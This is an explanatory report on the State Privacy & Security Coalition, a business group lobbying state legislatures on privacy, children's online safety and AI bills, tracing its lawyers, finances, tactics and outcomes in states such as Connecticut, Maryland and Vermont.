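# The State Privacy & Security Coalition: its influence on state technology law and the criticism it draws

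## What the coalition is, who belongs to it and what it asks for

The State Privacy & Security Coalition (SPSC) is an American business group that lobbies state legislatures on data privacy, children's online safety and artificial intelligence. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, as well as the retailer Target, the carmaker General Motors and the phone company Verizon. Since 2018, much of its work has concerned what a privacy law should look like if a state is determined to pass one.

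### Why the states matter

Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Bills failed in 2022 and 2024, and House Republicans introduced another, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. By September, the experts interviewed for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) gave it almost no chance of passing that year. A recurring obstacle is federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The SECURE Data Act would largely override the states' privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill* (2026), and lawmakers from states with strong privacy laws have little reason to vote for that.

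So the states passed their own laws, starting with the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A comprehensive privacy law gives residents general rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them, across most industries. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, reported that 23 states had such laws in November 2026, after Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont joined that year. The law professor Daniel Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, explains that all of these laws apply to companies outside the state that do business there or collect residents' data. A Vermont law can therefore change what Google may do with a Vermont resident's data.

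Most of the laws let people see, correct and delete their data. They usually let a company sell data or use it for targeted advertising and profiling until the person objects (an opt-out rule), but require the company to get consent before using data that the law classes as sensitive (an opt-in rule). The choice of rule determines what happens to the data of people who do nothing.

Many of the laws also contain a data minimization rule, which limits how much data a business may collect. Chanes Martinez, one of SPSC's lawyers, described the version it favors to New Mexico legislators in October 2025. Under that version, a business may collect what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes it has disclosed to the consumer. A stricter version limits collection to what the requested service needs, regardless of what the business has disclosed. Under the stricter rule,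 a flashlight app could not collect location data for advertising, even if it disclosed that purpose, because it does not need the data to work as a flashlight. Chanes Martinez called it a misconception that a broad privacy policy gives companies free rein, and pointed to recent federal and Californian enforcement cases, but under the version SPSC favors, the company still writes the purposes used to judge its data collection.

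A private right of action lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law, instead of leaving enforcement to the state attorney general. A right to cure gives a company typically 30 to 60 days to fix a violation before it faces a penalty. This right expires after a few years in some states and is permanent in others.

### Members, money and legal form

SPSC said in a February 2026 letter to a Maryland Senate committee that its members included over 30 companies and seven trade associations, in retail, telecommunications, technology, cars, healthcare and payment cards. Its membership has changed little since early 2020, when it counted 30 companies and eight associations. In a February 2025 letter to Maryland's House, it counted over 30 companies and six associations.

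These letters give totals and sectors, not names. SPSC does name members on the "About Us" page of its website. A Vermont legislator and critic of the coalition, Monique Priestley (2026), in *Response to National Industry Lobbyist Comparison Document*, copied 23 names from it:

- **Technology and media:** Adobe, Amazon, DIRECTV, Dropbox, Google, Meta, Yahoo
- **Telecommunications:** AT&T, Charter, Cox, T-Mobile, Verizon
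- **Health and pharmacy:** Hims & Hers, Humana, McKesson, Walgreens
- **Other companies:** Capital One, General Motors, H&R Block, RELX, Target
- **Trade associations:** IAB (the online advertising industry's body) and NetChoice

Priestley's list identifies the main interests in the coalition but is incomplete. It ends with "among others" and names about ten fewer companies and five fewer associations than SPSC counts in its own totals.

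The coalition began around 2004, when a group of internet companies started working together against a Utah spyware bill, and it incorporated in 2008 mainly to make billing easier, according to a 2008 trade press report, ClickZ's *Google, AOL and Others Make State Policy Coalition Official*. Google, AOL, Yahoo, eBay and Facebook took part, alongside Verizon, AT&T and Comcast. They held weekly calls, wrote joint letters and drafted model bills. The coalition later spread into retail, cars and healthcare, which helps its lobbying because a legislator can dismiss a complaint from Meta more easily than the same complaint from Meta, Humana and Target. Politico's *The man quietly rewriting American privacy law* (2024) reports that Kingman, SPSC's lead lawyer, calls having many industries behind the same message the coalition's "secret sauce".

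Legally, SPSC is a business league, a tax-exempt association that promotes its members' common interests. Each voting member has one vote on matters such as board elections and the admission of new members. SPSC's tax return for 2024, which the nonprofit-data site Siviq reproduces, lists nine unpaid directors and no employees. Members paid $1.85 million in dues that year. SPSC spent $1.45 million, of which $1.16 million, or about 80%, went to Kingman's firm, Mariner Strategies.

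The coalition's income rose from $480,000 in 2010 to $1.03 million in 2019 and $1.9 million by 2023, according to ProPublica's *State Privacy And Security Coalition Inc*, a collection of the coalition's tax returns. Income grew fastest in the years when states took up privacy bills. Dues are only part of what members spend, since they also lobbied in their own names, at least in 2008.

Those records show that SPSC had no assets at the end of 2024 because it shut its old corporation and moved $1.73 million to a new one in Massachusetts. It told the tax authorities that it "continues to operate as it always has". The address it gave for the new corporation is that of Mariner Strategies.

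### The lawyers who speak for it

The coalition has no staff and in practice operates through its outside counsel. For its first decade, that was Jim Halpert, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, who arranged its incorporation and signed its letters to legislators. DLA Piper also registered as the coalition's lobbyist in Washington State, at $555 an hour, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *DLA Piper LLP (US) lobbying for State Privacy & Security Coalition* (2020).

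Andrew Kingman began working for the coalition in 2018, a few months before California passed its law. He had previously been a lobbyist for AT&T, seeking cell tower permits from local officials in Massachusetts. By February 2020 he was signing letters as SPSC's general counsel. He stayed at DLA Piper until 2021 and has represented the coalition through Mariner Strategies since 2022. SPSC is one of his several clients and, according to his Federalist Society biography, works in all 50 states. Halpert later became general counsel of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

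William Chanes Martinez, an associate attorney at Mariner Strategies, now shares the job. He and Kingman both signed the February 2026 Maryland letter as counsel. The State of Wisconsin's *State Privacy and Security Coalition, Inc* registration also lists Kingman as SPSC's only authorized lobbyist in the state, from December 2024 with no end date.

### Steering bills instead of killing them

Halpert and Kingman both favored compromise when a legislature was set on regulating. Politico reported that Halpert considered killing bills in every state an endless, futile task and thought it easier to support a compromise that lawmakers could accept. Kingman tells a bill's sponsor early on that businesses will probably oppose it, and offers to help write a version they will not actively block.

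On a podcast in 2020, Kingman described the aim more bluntly, saying that the coalition's "jewel in the crown" was keeping other legislatures from adopting a law like California's. The two statements are consistent, because a legislator who wants a privacy law and already has an acceptable draft has less need to copy California's.

Two letters to the same Maryland committee show how SPSC moved from opposing a bill outright to seeking a version it could support. In SPSC's February 2020 letter, Kingman asked the committee not to advance a bill based on California's law. By 2024, other states had passed laws that industry could accept, which gave SPSC models to promote. Kingman (2024), writing that February, opposed Maryland's new bill "in its current form" but hoped to see an improved version enacted that year. The main complaint was that the bill contained provisions found in no other state's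 law and lacked some found in all of them.

Some of SPSC's case against California's law concerned its drafting. In *Statement of Jim Halpert*, Halpert (2019) told New York senators that the law had been written in three weeks behind closed doors, with about 50 drafting errors. He also cited an estimate, commissioned by California's own attorney general's office, that compliance would cost $55 billion. Kingman added that, counting pending changes, the law would have been amended eight times in just over two years. These were reasonable grounds for not copying the text in 2020. But SPSC also disliked how much data and activity the law covered, an objection that better drafting would not have resolved. Although SPSC advised against copying the law, Halpert asked New York to "color within the lines of California" and go no further than that state had, if it had to act before Congress did.

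### The standing requests

SPSC's requests have stayed much the same across these letters, and its opponents describe the industry's template in similar terms. The *Data Privacy Report* (2026) from Issue One, an advocacy group, lists the template's features as narrow definitions of sensitive data, enforcement by the attorney general alone and no private right of action. The two sides disagree about the reasons for these provisions.

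SPSC presses hardest for enforcement by the attorney general alone. In a May 2024 email that Politico obtained, Kingman urged Vermont business groups to push for language giving the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce that state's bill. Halpert defended this position in 2019 by arguing that privacy duties are so bound up with daily operations that businesses will inevitably make innocent mistakes, which class actions would punish.

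Kingman (2024) made the argument most fully in a March letter to a Vermont House committee. Lawyers had filed more than 1,000 class actions in five years under Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Kingman put the average cost of defending a frivolous case at $500,000 and argued that companies therefore settle even when they have complied with the law. Some withhold useful services, such as fraud checks, from Illinois residents. Kingman also argued that the suits rarely help the people they are brought for, since in a federal consumer agency's sample of 562 cases, 87% of the resolved class actions brought nothing to class members who were not named in the suit.

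Kingman took the 87% figure from a paper by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, which campaigns against such lawsuits, and the letter's other studies come from the same institute. Low payouts are also weak evidence about deterrence, because a company may change its practices for fear of a suit, whatever plaintiffs later collect. In Kingman's own account, the Illinois lawsuits did change what companies do, though SPSC contends that they changed the wrong practices.

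On this point the coalition is defending existing law. All 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws in March 2025 had made their attorneys general responsible for enforcement, according to Privacy Daily's *State Officials and Privacy Lobbyist Debate Private Right of Action* (2025). California also has a privacy agency and allows private suits over data breaches.

SPSC asks for **a narrow definition of "sale"**. A right to opt out of the sale of data covers only what the statute counts as a sale. Kingman objected in 2020 that California's definition included a company's use of a free analytics tool to understand its website's visitors. SPSC considers it absurd to call that a sale, since no money changes hands. A privacy advocate may think it needs an opt-out because the visitors' data still goes to another company. Halpert also worried that opt-outs would put smaller advertising companies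 out of business and that fraudsters would use them to escape fraud detection.

SPSC says it strongly supports opt-in consent for sensitive data, but it wants a narrow definition of the category. A 2026 Maryland bill would have added any data that a company processes to identify a sensitive trait. Under that rule, a grocery receipt could be ordinary data for one company and sensitive data for another that used it to look for pregnancies. SPSC objected that the legal status of the same data should not depend on how someone characterizes the processing. It proposed Colorado's rule instead, which covers the inference itself once a company has drawn it and uses it to indicate the trait.

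The coalition also asked Maryland not to extend the term "precise geolocation data" to cover phones and vehicles themselves. It argued that a device is not necessarily tied to a particular consumer, and that the law already covers any data that is. This may be sound drafting advice, but it comes from a group that includes General Motors and several of the largest phone companies. In California, SPSC has opposed a bill on sensitive personal information and two on location data, according to CalMatters' tracking page, *State Privacy and Security Coalition, Inc*.

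The coalition asks for privacy laws to be consistent from state to state. Halpert was already complaining in 2008 about "idiosyncratic state-by-state regulation" of internet advertising. Chanes Martinez argued that matching laws would help both consumers and companies, because people's rights and companies' duties would stay the same when data crossed a state line. Halpert and Kingman both said they would prefer a single federal law, with consistency among the states as the next best option.

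Differences between state laws do raise costs, especially for small companies without compliance departments. But to make their laws consistent, states need a law to match, and the choice affects how strict their rules are. In May 2026 SPSC gave Vermont legislators a comparison of their bill with Connecticut's privacy law, which it treated as the national standard, but it used the version passed in 2022. Priestley objected that Connecticut had since strengthened the law with amendments signed in June 2025, and that its legislature had just voted to tighten it again. Matching the 2022 version would therefore have left Vermont out of step with Connecticut's current law.

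## How it shapes privacy laws, and what critics say

Industry groups most often ask other states to match Virginia's privacy law, passed in 2021, or Connecticut's more protective version, passed in 2022. Lobbyists have mostly offered the Virginia model to Republican states and the Connecticut model to Democratic ones, according to the privacy group EPIC and the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which grade the laws. Connecticut's main addition requires companies to honor a browser setting that automatically opts a person out on the websites they visit.

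### Supplying the text

*Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022) reports that Amazon, an SPSC member, supplied the first draft of Virginia's law. The bill's chief sponsor, Senator Dave Marsden, said an Amazon lobbyist wrote it, and he defended relying on business because "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything". Feathers and Ng don't report any SPSC role in the drafting. After the bill passed, SPSC's former general counsel, Jim Halpert, served on a ten-member committee that advised on implementing the law and included no consumer or privacy groups.

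SPSC was directly involved in Utah's privacy law. Senator Kirk Cullimore started from language sent by a constituent, a lawyer for technology companies in California whom he would not name. In February 2022, SPSC lobbyist Anton van Seventer helped Cullimore introduce a substitute text. *Laboratories of Capture*, a 2026 report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for Issue One, adds that van Seventer told the hearing he hoped other states, and eventually Congress, would adopt Utah's approach. *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield*, published by The Record in January 2024, noted that Utah's law does not require consent for the use of sensitive data. This is hard to reconcile with SPSC's statement that it strongly supports such consent.

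SPSC has also used the models to argue against bills. It asked Hawaii's legislators to drop a privacy bill that strayed too far from Virginia's law, and the bill stalled. In Maryland, it marked up the whole text of a stronger bill and sent it to the sponsor, Sara Love. She described its message as "We are redlining your bill to be Virginia or Delaware". Delaware's law is closely related to Connecticut's.

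Montana's experience raises doubts about how much SPSC values consistency. In 2023, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, wanted to copy Connecticut's law. He told The Record that industry representatives tried to weaken his bill, although a lobbyist had told Maryland legislators that companies would fully support the Connecticut text. Zeng and colleagues identify Kingman as the lobbyist, whom The Record did not name, who publicly praised Zolnikov's draft and privately urged him to abandon the Connecticut model. If they are right, SPSC asked Montana to depart from a model it promoted elsewhere. Zolnikov kept the browser opt-out in his bill.

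### Negotiating with sponsors

Connecticut's own law came out of a negotiation between Senator James Maroney and Kingman. A 2020 bill by the Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, would have let people sue companies, but it failed, and a revised version died in committee in 2021. Maroney had been trying to pass a privacy bill for three years before he met Kingman, and at first distrusted him because lobbyists had kept blocking it. The two discussed which provisions SPSC's members would accept and which they would fight. Maroney told Politico, in *The man quietly rewriting American privacy law*, that SPSC never supported the resulting bill but eventually "stood down". The bill passed in 2022 without a private right of action, and at least seven states had copied it by September 2024.

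SPSC is useful to a bill's sponsor because it can call off opposition. It reported spending only $4,055.50 on lobbying in Connecticut in 2021 and 2022, according to Zeng and colleagues, while Google, Meta and Amazon each reported between $133,000 and $191,000. Although the companies' totals may include lobbying on other bills, the gap suggests that SPSC's bargaining power came from what its members could do if talks failed.

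In Maine, Kingman persuaded a legislator to withdraw a bill that copied California's law and replace it with one based on Connecticut's. Senator Lisa Keim, a Republican who consulted him on her bill, told Politico that he was "very honest about who he's representing". Lobbyists for two SPSC members, Meta and Charter, also worked on the first draft of Keim's bill.

A stronger bill from Representative Maggie O'Neil, which competed with Keim's, generated 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. Between October 2023 and April 2024, SPSC spent about $44,000 in months when it reported lobbying only on these two bills. Kingman argued that O'Neil's bill would isolate Maine's economy because it differed so much from other states' laws.

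The committee nevertheless chose O'Neil's bill, after removing its private right of action. The bill passed the House but narrowly failed in the Senate, according to EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund. Zeng and colleagues write that neither bill advanced, which overlooks the House vote. SPSC had gained a rival bill to support by winning over a sponsor, but neither bill became law that session.

### Working through local businesses

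Vermont's 2024 bill went well beyond Connecticut's law. It restricted data collection to what a requested service needs, banned the sale of sensitive data and included a limited private right of action. Kingman argued against the state's proposals himself. He also held weekly calls with Vermont business groups to plan their messages against the bill. He told Politico the calls had begun that spring, when drafts first appeared. His May 6 email on enforcement went to a list that included the state's Chamber of Commerce, Ski Areas Association and trade group for retailers and grocers.

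Legislators did not know about the calls. Senator Becca White, who backed the bill, found it odd that ski resorts had been silent on a measure affecting land use on their mountains and then objected to a privacy bill. White thought the pressure had persuaded colleagues because they believed it was uncoordinated. The pressure divided the legislature. Some senators tried to bring the bill closer to Kingman's suggestions, while the House held firm.

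The bill passed as the session ended on May 11. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it in June, citing the competitiveness of Vermont businesses. The House voted to override the veto, but the Senate fell a few votes short. Through a records request, Politico obtained 84 emails urging the veto and found that 57 came from businesses belonging to the three associations.

That is 68% of the emails, which is good evidence that the associations' members dominated the written appeals to the governor, but it does not establish that Kingman prompted them. Many Vermont businesses may belong to at least one of these groups, and those that follow legislation closely enough to write to a governor are probably more likely to be members. Without knowing how common membership is, nobody can tell whether 57 is unusually high. The May 6 email also came before the bill passed, and the part Politico published was about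 the bill's wording, not a veto. The emails also don't show what Scott would have done without them.

Critics call this kind of campaign astroturfing, meaning manufactured grassroots support. Matt Schwartz, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Consumer Reports, said the small-business opposition he met was suspiciously uniform and disciplined. But these were real businesses, and the Chamber and the Ski Areas Association told Politico that the bill would cause problems for their members. The stronger complaint, about disclosure, came from White, who said business owners denied coordinating with Big Tech while someone who worked for it was regularly giving them messages. Neither the Chamber nor the Ski Areas Association answered when Politico asked whether it had worked with Kingman.

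### Counting lobbyists and states

Critics often cite a count of 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms, which Feathers and Ng published in The Markup. The reporters reviewed hearing testimony, public comments and lobbying records in the 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021. Their total is for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TechNet and SPSC combined, and they gave no separate figure for SPSC.

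The count includes anyone who actively represented one of these clients while a state was considering a privacy bill, so some may have worked only on other matters. It also probably misses people, because several states had no up-to-date records. Feathers and Ng concluded that weak disclosure rules made it impossible to quantify how the lobbying had changed the laws.

Politico found, from public records and interviews with legislators, that SPSC had lobbied in at least 32 states that were considering privacy rules. In at least 22 of them, Kingman had worked to block tougher rules or support business-friendly laws. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund conflate the two findings when they write that SPSC did this in all 32. Both numbers count states where the coalition was active, and its results in those states varied widely.

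### The critics' case and the replies

Consumer Reports supported Connecticut's bill in 2022, and Kingman cited that support when he promoted the model in Vermont. Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, told Politico that the endorsement no longer held. He said the group had backed Connecticut's bill to stop a weaker one and now points out the bill's loopholes in every state it visits. He added that SPSC was "quite aware of this fact".

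Kingman replies that he is not neutral but tries to be "an honest broker and explain the consequences". Charlie Fisher, a consumer advocate who sat on an Oregon working group with him, partly supports that description. He called Kingman the "good cop" among industry lobbyists, the rest of whom rejected proposals outright. But Kingman's openness about whom he represents does not address Brookman's complaint about the outdated endorsement.

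Kingman's larger defense is that laws get passed. By his count in 2024, over half of the US population had some form of privacy protection, and he was proud of SPSC's part in that. Schwartz countered that a weak law can be worse than none because it is full of loopholes and nearly unenforceable. Whether Schwartz is right depends on what a state would otherwise have done. Connecticut strengthened its law in 2023, 2025 and 2026, so starting with a modest law did not prevent improvement there. Maryland, however, considered privacy bills for several years and then passed a much stronger law than Connecticut's original.

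In January 2025, EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund scored 19 state privacy laws out of 100 and gave nine of them failing grades. Half of the points were for data minimization, a private right of action and the powers of regulators. California scored highest with 69 (a B+), and Maryland got a B-. Connecticut scored 22 (a D), Virginia 11 and Utah 6.

The scores are easy to check because the criteria are published, but they measure how closely a law matches what the two groups want. A legislator who accepts SPSC's argument that private lawsuits do more harm than good would not deduct 14 points from a law for not allowing them. The grades also predate Connecticut's last two rounds of amendments.

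*The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State ‘Privacy’ Laws* gives SPSC the harshest label, "industry front group". The short 2025 document, which is on EPIC's website under the name of the civil rights group Color of Change, says SPSC has got the private right of action removed in just about every state where it lobbied. The footnote cites The Record, where nobody uses the term "front group". The claim about the private right of action does appear there, but as an estimate by R.J. Cross, a PIRG campaigner who opposes SPSC.

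Criticizing SPSC's name is fairer than calling it a front group, because a front group hides who is behind it and SPSC names many of its members on its website. Zolnikov complained that the name sounds like a coalition of states that want privacy. SPSC's representatives have also not always appeared under that name. The Vermont Legislature's *S.71 (Act 145)* (2026) page, in its witness list for the state's latest privacy bill, gives Kingman's affiliation only as Mariner Strategies, his law firm.

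Zeng and colleagues make the most detailed case against the industry, using studies of seven states. They watched hearings, read testimony and compared lobbying registrations or spending around the time of each bill. Their best evidence is the hearing records. The spending figures are weaker because a company's lobbying budget can rise for many reasons, and only the Maine figures isolate months in which some groups lobbied solely on the privacy bills. The researchers also chose states that illustrate a "playbook", so it is unclear how typical those states are.

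SPSC generally responds that businesses need certainty and that it works with policymakers and advocates on consistent rules. Some legislators find this persuasive. Marjorie Smith, a Democrat who helped write New Hampshire's law, found the case for similar state laws compelling and did not think lobbyists had weakened the bill. In Maryland, Love disagreed, reasoning that the same companies already adapt to different rules in Europe.

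### Data minimization in two statutes

The dispute over data minimization concerns a few words in the laws. Since its 2025 amendments, Connecticut's law has limited collection to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes a company has disclosed, according to *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that takes money from technology companies. Maryland's law uses the same phrase but ties it to providing or maintaining the product or service the consumer requested.

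A flashlight app that collected location data for advertising would fail Maryland's test. In Connecticut, once the company had disclosed that purpose, the test would be whether the data was reasonably necessary and proportionate for advertising.

The critics are right that Connecticut lets companies choose the purpose against which their data collection is judged. SPSC can fairly answer that a regulator may still find the collection excessive for the disclosed purpose, and that a company needs consent for a materially new purpose incompatible with the old ones. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund overstated the problem when they listed Connecticut as having no data minimization requirements. Maryland's rule also has a gap, since it limits the collection of ordinary data but not its later use. The two states differ more on sensitive data, which Maryland allows companies to process only where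 strictly necessary, even with consent, and bans them from selling.

### Defeats, and a second attempt in Vermont

Maryland's 2024 law was SPSC's clearest defeat on privacy. Love said that harder lobbying only made legislators more determined to pass "something that matters". The law bans targeted advertising to minors, but it contains no private right of action, so SPSC still won on the issue it cares about most.

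Connecticut has since moved away from the version that SPSC promoted. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 4 on May 27, 2026. It bans the sale of precise location data and lets residents delete their information from registered data brokers through one central system, as EPIC's *Connecticut Enacts Third Update to CT Data Privacy Act* (2026) explains. The law also narrows the exemption for publicly available information. Two weeks earlier, SPSC had warned Vermont that narrowing this exemption raised First Amendment questions.

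Four states enacted comprehensive privacy laws in 2026. Vermont is the best test of SPSC's influence because the coalition's objections to a late draft are public.

Vermont's business groups kept pressing for a Connecticut-style law after the veto. In 2025 the Chamber supported a rival bill based on Connecticut's original text, according to Privacy Daily's *Consumer Groups Urges Vermont to Pass Stronger Privacy Bill Than Other States* (2025). In April 2026 more than 100 businesses and professional associations signed a letter against a stronger draft. House committee chair Michael Marcotte told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Lawmakers race to finish data privacy bill amid outcry from businesses*, that the letter carried "a lot of weight with the governor" and with the committee.

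Supporters of the stronger draft also organized. Vermont Business Magazine's *People vs Big Tech* reported that more than 1,400 Vermonters, including over 100 businesses, signed a letter backing it. The Vermont Chamber of Commerce's *Data Privacy Bill Advances with Significant Changes Following Intense Debate* (2026) made an accusation usually aimed at industry, complaining that "national lobbying groups" were pushing Vermont toward stricter rules.

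On May 12, SPSC submitted its chart comparing Vermont's draft with Connecticut's law. Priestley answered 49 objections, but the complaint that SPSC relied on Connecticut's 2022 text is only partly fair. The chart's legend lists the 2023 and 2025 amendments, and its data minimization entry uses the 2025 wording. The table compares seven of the disputed provisions with the law Scott signed on June 16, using the Future of Privacy Forum's description of that law.

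| Subject | Draft that SPSC criticized | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | Allowed against companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue | None; only the attorney general enforces |
| Data minimization | One standard for both collection and use | Connecticut's rule, tied to disclosed purposes |
| Use of sensitive data | Only where strictly necessary | With consent, where reasonably necessary for the purpose of collection |
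| Sale of sensitive data | Banned | Allowed with consent |
| Agents acting for consumers | Can exercise every right | Can only opt out |
| Nonprofits | Only certain kinds exempt | Only certain kinds exempt |
| Publicly available information | Narrow exemption | Narrow exemption, similar to Connecticut's 2026 version |

SPSC got its way on the first five and lost on the last two, but it was not alone in wanting these changes. The Chamber had its own lawyer working on the bill, and legislators knew that Scott had already vetoed a stricter one. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's summary, *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026), credits business groups in general with encouraging the alignment with Connecticut.

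EPIC and Consumer Reports urged senators to reject the final bill. EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, called passing it "worse than passing nothing at all" (EPIC, 2026). Priestley had presented the bill on the committee's behalf, and the House had approved it by 129 votes to 3. The Future of Privacy Forum ranks the law among the broadest in the country, partly because it lets people contest some automated decisions and find out who bought their data. It takes effect in 2028. The legislature declared that it would consider adding a private right of action if the attorney general does not get enough money to enforce the law.

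## Its record on children's online safety and AI bills

SPSC usually offered legislators its own text for privacy bills, but in its letters on children's online safety, it asked them to reject the bills. It opposed a Connecticut AI bill while also proposing edits to it.

### What a design code requires

An age-appropriate design code requires companies to consider children's interests and privacy when designing online services that children are likely to use. California passed the first American code in 2022, modeled on a British one that came into force in 2020. The California code covers services "likely to be accessed" by anyone under 18. *Working the Refs*, a 2023 review by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the large technology companies, lists the code's main duties. Companies must give children the highest privacy settings by default, consider in advance how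 a product's design could endanger them, alert them to location monitoring, and avoid "dark patterns", which are interface tricks that lead people to give up personal information.

SPSC sent at least four letters, all signed by Kingman, against bills based on California's code, one to Maryland and one to Minnesota in each of 2023 and 2024. Its March 2023 letter to Maryland and April 2023 letter to Minnesota are nearly identical. In all four letters, SPSC offered to help find a better approach but proposed no alternative wording. It complained, for instance, that the bills treated a 4-year-old like a 16-year-old, while the British guidance distinguishes stages of development. The criticism is reasonable, and separate rules for different age groups could have addressed it, but SPSC did not suggest any.

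### Age checks, vulnerable teenagers and free speech

SPSC's most practical objection was that the codes would lead companies to collect more data. Seventeen-year-olds use nearly every kind of website, so nearly every website would be covered, and a company cannot treat minors differently without knowing which users are minors. SPSC predicted that companies would check everyone's age and that adults would find it harder to read lawful material anonymously.

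Under a new provision in Maryland's 2024 bill, businesses did not have to verify ages. In its February 2024 letter, SPSC called the provision "meaningless" given the bill's other requirements. It quoted the federal judge in a case against California's code, who had noted that even supposedly less invasive methods might involve a face scan.

But a company can avoid age checks by giving every user the protective settings, such as having location tracking off by default. SPSC's members may dislike that option, since several of them earn money from data about adults. It works less well for content, because no news site wants to limit all its readers to material suitable for a six-year-old. SPSC's objection is therefore much stronger against rules about content than against rules about privacy settings.

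SPSC also argued that the codes would hurt vulnerable young people. It said a website that had to treat a teenager like a young child might withhold information the teenager was seeking about gender or sexual orientation, or demand a name and birthdate first. It also said a newspaper would need two versions of its reporting on the war in Ukraine, one of them sanitized.

Both examples rest on SPSC's claim that companies would have to alter content that could be "materially detrimental" to a child. In California's law, that phrase restricts how companies use a child's personal data, and no clause requires a newspaper to remove a story. However, the law also required companies to report on how their content could harm minors and to plan how to reduce the risk, which might lead a cautious company to alter content anyway. Minnesota's Star Tribune argued that the state's bill could "easily bankrupt"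 it. The Tech Transparency Project points out that the paper's chief executive, Steve Grove, used to run Google News Lab.

Supporters of the codes think companies' current practices are the greater danger to these teenagers. EPIC (2025) told Vermont senators that companies track minors' behavior and use the data to keep each one on the platform as long as possible, through features such as endless scroll and push notifications. EPIC argued that this takes away minors' control of their online experience and puts their physical safety and data at risk. A teenager who has not come out to their family has reason to fear an age check, but also to want platforms to collect less data about them.

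SPSC told Maryland's senators not to take its word for the bill's dangers and quoted civil society groups that it said shared its view. Two of the quotations, from Equality New Mexico and the ACLU of New Mexico, came from a hearing in New Mexico. The third came from a letter about a federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. The quotations are good evidence that some civil liberties groups worry about vague definitions of harm, but SPSC was wrong to present them as comments on Maryland's bill.

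SPSC's constitutional objection grew stronger once it had a court ruling to cite. In its January 2024 letter to a Minnesota commission, SPSC wrote that a federal judge had found "every single provision" of California's code unconstitutional. That overstated the preliminary ruling, in which the judge found that the challenge was likely to succeed and blocked the law in the meantime. SPSC also cited the judge's concern that the law singled out certain speakers, since it covered for-profit companies but not governments or nonprofits.

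Supporters of kids codes answer that the codes regulate design and the use of data, not speech. In 2024, an appeals court found that the part of California's code about reporting and reducing harm from content likely violated the First Amendment, according to Biometric Update's *Nebraska and Vermont introduce kids code bills despite big tech backlash*. SPSC therefore had a good argument against that part. Supporters responded by redrafting the codes, and Nebraska and Vermont took up versions that differed significantly from California's.

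### What happened to the design codes

The table combines the Tech Transparency Project's account of the 2023 bills with a list of enacted codes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025).

| Bill | SPSC's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland SB 844 (2023) | Opposed | The House passed a version, which went no further |
| Minnesota SF 2810 (2023–2024) | Opposed twice | The House passed a version inside a larger bill in 2023, but Minnesota had no code by June 2025 |
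| Maryland SB 571 (2024) | Opposed | Enacted in 2024 |
| Nebraska LB 504 (2025) | None known | Signed May 30, 2025 |
| Vermont S.69 (2025) | None known | Signed June 12, 2025 |

SPSC clearly lost on Maryland's code, which passed in the same year as the state's strict privacy law. The coalition got the outcome it wanted when bills failed in Maryland in 2023 and in Minnesota, but it was one of several opponents. NetChoice, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress also testified against the 2023 Maryland bill, and Minnesota's largest newspaper lobbied against the bill there.

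Vermont enacted its design code a year after Governor Scott vetoed the 2024 privacy bill, which had included one. Stokes (2025), writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), called the new bill premature while the California case continued. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Vermont and Nebraska* notes that both states enacted codes even though California's was still blocked and Maryland's was being challenged in court. No SPSC letter from 2025 or 2026 about a design code has come to light.

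### Connecticut's SB 2 and the human reviewer

State AI bills often concern high-risk AI systems, which make or strongly influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or health care. The bills usually divide duties between the company that builds a system (the developer) and the company that uses it to make decisions about people (the deployer).

Connecticut's SB 2, which Senator Maroney championed in 2025, followed this pattern. Companies would have had to assess their systems for the risk of discrimination, plan how to reduce it and disclose how they had tested them. People disadvantaged by a decision would have received an explanation and a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. The attorney general alone would have enforced the law, as SPSC prefers.

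SPSC opposed the bill anyway. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), a committee's summary of the testimony, records the edits Chanes Martinez proposed. He wanted to count a system as high-risk only if no human reviewed its decisions. He also wanted to remove the term "integrator", a third category for companies that build someone else's AI system into their own products. He proposed removing general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and replacing "discriminatory or harmful content" with "unlawful content" in another passage.

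The edit about human review would have changed the bill most, because it would have limited the law to software that rejects people without human review. Suppose software scores 1,000 job applications, and a recruiter looks through the ranked list, interviews the top 20 applicants and rejects the rest. Under SB 2, the software could count as high-risk because its scores strongly influence who gets an interview. Under SPSC's edit, the employer could say that a human had reviewed the decisions, and it would no longer have to test the software or explain the rejections.

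There is a serious case for the edit. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, told the same committee that a fully automated decision carries a different level of risk from a human decision made with AI's help. A careful reviewer can catch mistakes, and a broad definition may create paperwork for tools that do little harm. But the recruiter in the example may never open the application ranked 600th, and so wouldn't notice if the software had scored it unfairly. An exemption for human review would need to specify how much review is enough, or a company could escape the law by having an employee approve the software's list.

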